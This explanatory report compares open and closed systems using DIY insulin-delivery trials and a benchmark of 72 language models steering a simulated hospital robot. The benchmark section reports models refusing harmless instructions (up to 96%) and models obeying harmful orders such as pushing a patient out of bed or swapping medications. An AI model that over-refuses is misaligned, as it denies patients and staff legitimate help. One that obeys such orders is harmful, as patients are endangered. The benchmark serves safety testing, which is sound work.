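An automated insulin delivery system has a sensor that measures glucose, an algorithm that calculates how much insulin the person needs, and a pump that delivers it. These parts roughly correspond to perception, control and actuation in a self-driving car. The algorithm adjusts the flow every five minutes, according to the American Diabetes Association (2022).

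The iPhone app Loop, for example, predicts the user's glucose from recent readings, the insulin already delivered and the carbohydrates the user has entered. In simplified form,

insulin needed = (predicted glucose − target) ÷ fall in glucose per unit of insulin

If the app predicts a glucose level of 200 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), the target is 110 and one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50, the user needs 1.8 units. The user has to enter the figure of 50, so a wrong setting can cause a wrong dose even if the software has no fault.

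Patients and their families started sharing such controllers because they did not want to wait for manufacturers. *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems* traces this to the #WeAreNotWaiting community, founded in 2013, and its OpenAPS project of 2015. OpenAPS first ran on small separate computers, and phone apps such as AndroidAPS and Loop followed. Loop originally worked only with certain Medtronic pumps that accepted unsecured remote commands, so a security weakness helped make the open system possible. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned against unapproved devices and algorithms in 2019, according to The Hospitalist.

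These projects publish control algorithms, not neural network weights. A programmer can read the rule that sets a dose and change it without retraining a model. The sensors and pumps are mostly commercial products, so only the control software between them is open.

### The CREATE trial

The best evidence on safety comes from CREATE, a randomised trial in New Zealand reported in *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (Burnside, Lewis and colleagues, 2022). The participants were 48 children and 49 adults, aged 7 to 70. The researchers assigned 44 of them to a modified version of AndroidAPS and 53 to a control group, which also had pumps and glucose sensors but no algorithm connecting them.

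The main measure was the share of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL. After 24 weeks, this share had risen from 61.2% to 71.2% with the open-source system and fallen from 57.7% to 54.5% in the control group. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval 9.2 to 18.8), or 3 hours and 21 minutes a day.

Because participants were assigned at random, the difference is unlikely to come from more motivated people choosing the open-source system. Only 6% of the children and 18% of the adults had used an automated system before, according to MDedge's *‘DIY’ artificial pancreas systems found to be safe, effective* (2022). But all participants had used a pump for at least six months, and they received their system as part of a trial instead of assembling it alone.

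Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis. This is limited evidence, because 44 people over 24 weeks add up to only about 20 person-years. By the rule of three, the true rate of severe hypoglycaemia could be as high as 15 events per 100 person-years. The researchers then gave both groups the open-source system for another 24 weeks. There were again no severe events, which lowers the upper limit to about 5 per 100 person-years. Over the whole period, time in range was about 12 percentage points higher with the system than without it.

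In CREATE, an open controller did better than people adjusting their own pumps. The control group had no automation, so the trial doesn't show whether a closed controller would have done better or worse.

### Two very different counts of severe events

*A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) followed 558 people for six months after they started using Loop on their own or with help from its community. Their average time in range rose from 67% to 73%. They had 51 episodes of severe low blood sugar, a rate of 18.7 per 100 person-years.

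Before starting Loop, the same people had reported a rate of 181, almost ten times as high. Loop may well have prevented many severe lows, but the two rates were measured differently. Participants had to recall the earlier events, whereas during the study the researchers asked about new ones every week and checked the descriptions. Some people may also have started Loop after an unusually bad few months, and they would probably have had fewer severe lows afterward even without it.

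The study attributed only one of the 51 events to Loop, but a better algorithm might have prevented some of the other 50. Investigators face the same difficulty when they decide whether a driving model caused a crash or merely failed to prevent it.

The participants were also unusual. Their glucose control was already good on average, and 70% of those who gave their income had household incomes of at least $100,000. The analysis excluded another 241 people who enrolled, mostly because they provided little or no data. If people with bad experiences were less likely to send data, the study underestimates the risk.

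*Improved Glycemia and Quality of Life With Open-Source AID*, by Alqahtani, Khan and colleagues, covers 1,442 patients at a Canadian clinic that installs and supports open-source systems. They had 14 severe lows and four cases of ketoacidosis over 1,840 patient-years. The rate of severe lows was 0.76 per 100 patient-years, about one twenty-fifth of the rate in the earlier study, although 78% of the clinic's patients also used Loop.

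The clinic's support probably prevented some events, and its patients may have had a lower risk to begin with. But the clinic's figure depends on patients reporting their own severe lows, and the poster doesn't mention asking them about these every week. Someone comparing one group's open system with another group's closed system could easily mistake a difference in counting for a difference in safety.

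### Open-source and commercial systems

Several small studies compare the open controllers with closed commercial ones. The most direct is *Comparison of Control-IQ and open-source AndroidAPS automated insulin delivery systems in adults*, in which 25 people used AndroidAPS for three months and then the commercial Control-IQ for another three. *Open-source automated insulin delivery shows comparable glycemic outcomes* (Hejla, Hawke and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of 143 young people with open-source systems and 55 with Tandem's commercial one. Type1Better's *Are open-source or commercial automated insulin delivery systems better for managing type 1 diabetes?* describes a Canadian study of 78 adults, and *A scoping review of Do-It-Yourself Automated Insulin Delivery system (DIY AID) use* includes a British study of 68 people.

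| People | Commercial system | Time in range, open-source minus commercial | Low glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 adults who used both | Control-IQ | −1.5 points | Less time low with the commercial system |
| 198 young people | Tandem t:slim | −0.4 points after six months | One severe low in each group |
| 78 Canadian adults | Various | +7 points | Slightly more lows with open-source systems, none severe |
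| 68 people in Britain | Medtronic 670G | +10 points | No clear difference |

The first two differences could easily be due to chance. The open-source systems did best when compared with the Medtronic 670G, an early commercial product, so the result may depend more on which closed system researchers choose than on whether a system is open.

In the study where the same people used both systems, average control was equal, but participants spent less time at low glucose with the commercial system, Control-IQ. Time in range, like a driving model's average path error, can hide a difference in the more dangerous kind of failure. The participants had chosen AndroidAPS themselves and may have set it to keep their glucose lower. Most were satisfied with Control-IQ but did not plan to switch to it.

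None of these studies is large enough to compare rates of severe events. With one severe low among 143 people and one among 55, either system could be several times as dangerous as the other. Hejla and colleagues also describe their patients as mainly "tech-savvy" and well controlled, and the clinic had built and supported the open-source systems.

Some evidence suggests that open controllers also work with more improvised equipment. In *Clinical characteristics, glycemic control & quality of life of patients*, Ventura, Messias and colleagues (2026) surveyed 62 AndroidAPS users in Brazil whose set-ups included an add-on Bluetooth transmitter and a pump with no automation of its own. On average, their glucose was in range 78.5% of the time. But these users had managed to build such a system and keep it running, so others might do worse with the same parts.

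*Initiation of Hybrid Closed‐Loop Artificial Pancreas System Improves Glycemic Control*, a case report from China, states that none of the main commercial products had approval there, so patients who wanted automation had to use open-source software. Since their alternative was not a commercial system, the comparison in CREATE is more relevant to them than the ones in the table.

### Language models in charge of a hospital robot

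The comparison of care robots favours closed models much more clearly, but it measures something different, namely how models respond to harmful instructions. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) gave 72 language models control of a robot in a simulated room with three patients, a nurse and a visitor. Each model could choose from 11 skills, such as moving to a bed, picking up an object or switching a machine on or off. It then received one of 270 harmful instructions, for example to ignore an emergency alarm, push a frail patient out of bed or give one patient another's medication.

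The models only wrote action plans, and a program returned results as if the robot had carried them out. Another language model, GPT-5.4, then reviewed each model's response and counted it as a violation if it judged the response to breach at least one of the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics. The violation rate is therefore the share of harmful instructions that led to a violation, including some that the model followed only in part.

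The median violation rate was 23.7% for the 26 proprietary models and 72.8% for the 46 open-weight ones. Nakao and Takemoto also rewrote each instruction as a harmless one and found no overall link between violations and needless refusals, so the proprietary models did not achieve their lower rate simply by refusing everything. Some proprietary models did refuse many harmless instructions, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, which refused 46% of them. Such refusals could also endanger a patient who needs help.

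### Do size and age explain the gap?

Newer models had fewer violations in both groups, and larger ones had fewer among the open-weight models. For the latter, Nakao and Takemoto's regression gives approximately

violation rate = 69% − 10.5 × size − 13 × release date

where size (on a logarithmic scale) and release date are measured in standard deviations above the average open-weight model, and the coefficients are percentage points. A model two standard deviations above average on both would have a predicted rate of about 22%, similar to the proprietary median. Few if any models are that far above average on both, so this is only a rough extrapolation.

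Release date can't explain the whole gap, because proprietary models had lower violation rates than open-weight models released at about the same time. Model size might explain some of the rest, but outsiders can't check this because the companies don't publish the sizes of their proprietary models. Better safety training is another plausible explanation.

The open-weight median also depends on which models were tested. Seventeen of the open-weight models were from the Llama family and had an average violation rate of 81%, so a hospital that picked a recent, large open-weight model could do much better than the median. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old closed model, had a violation rate of 93%, so choosing a closed model doesn't guarantee a low rate. The newest models in the test date from April 2026, and both open-weight and closed models have advanced since.

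Another weakness is that GPT-family models wrote most of the instructions and judged all the responses, including those of other GPT models. The researchers checked only 45 responses by hand. Still, Claude and Gemini had lower average violation rates than the GPT family, so bias towards GPT models can't explain the whole gap.

Adapting a model had unpredictable effects. Of 14 models that developers had retrained for medicine, seven had fewer violations than the general models they came from, and retraining brought no clear improvement overall. When a reminder to act responsibly was added to the prompts of the 17 worst models, their average violation rate fell only from 90% to 85%. With the reminder, one of them, a small medical model, refused 96% of harmless instructions, up from 7%.

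### Obedience and accidents

A robot that obeys a malicious order has not failed in the same way as one that misunderstands a good order. The total number of harmful actions depends on both:

harmful actions = harmful orders × share obeyed + ordinary orders × share carried out dangerously

Suppose a robot receives 10,000 orders, one of them harmful, and carries out one in 1,000 ordinary orders dangerously. At the median violation rates, it would take about 10.2 harmful actions with a closed model and 10.7 with an open-weight one. Although the open-weight violation rate is three times as high, the robot would take only about 5% more harmful actions. The difference would be much larger if harmful orders were common.

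The benchmark did not measure accidents, so it cannot show whether open-weight models cause more of them. Refusing harmful orders could still prevent some accidents, such as when a tired nurse asks for the wrong patient's medication by mistake. Closed models can also accept harmful orders. Lindahl (2025) reports on a separate study in which every model tested approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. The study's researchers called for independent safety certification like that in aviation or medicine.

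### What carries over to cars

The insulin results are most relevant to openpilot, whose users also add published software to commercial hardware and supervise it themselves. They make it more plausible that an open controller can match closed ones when the rest of the system is good. They are much weaker evidence about a driverless van that relies on open weights for perception, because a glucose sensor gives the algorithm one number every few minutes, while a driving model has to detect a child in images made of millions of pixels.

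Errors in driving also cause harm much faster. In the five minutes between two insulin adjustments, a car at 50 km/h travels more than four kilometres. Someone who notices falling glucose can often eat sugar in time, although a sleeping person may not notice. If Loop loses contact with the pump, the pump can return to its scheduled background dose, but a car whose driving model fails in the middle of a junction has no equally safe default.

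The insulin user supervises the system and is the person most at risk, so they have a strong reason to check the settings. A driving error, however, can kill a pedestrian who never agreed to the risk. In Varian's terms, the person deciding how much effort to spend on the car's safety has less to lose from a failure than everyone affected by it.

Insulin delivery also shows that publishing an algorithm does not rule out regulatory approval. Tidepool, a non-profit that took part in the Loop study, used the study's data to support an application for its own version of Loop, which the FDA cleared in 2023. The regulator could assess a fixed version with specified pumps and sensors. A driving regulator could do the same for a particular vehicle with particular weights, but the approval would be little evidence about the safety of a van with a pruned copy of the model and fewer cameras.

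The robot benchmark applies less well to self-driving cars, because a driving model mostly responds to the road and is seldom ordered to hurt someone. It would be more relevant to cars that accept spoken commands, such as a passenger's request to drive through a red light. Its results on medical retraining also support testing a model again after adapting it.

Researchers could also randomly assign drivers to openpilot or factory assistance, as CREATE did with its participants, so that the results would not be skewed by enthusiasts choosing openpilot. CREATE needed only 97 people because it measured time in range rather than severe events. A driving trial of that size could compare how often cars drift out of their lane, but not how often they crash. Detecting a halving of injury crashes would take the 47 million miles per group mentioned earlier, or roughly 4,000 cars per group for a year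 if each drove 12,000 miles with the system on.
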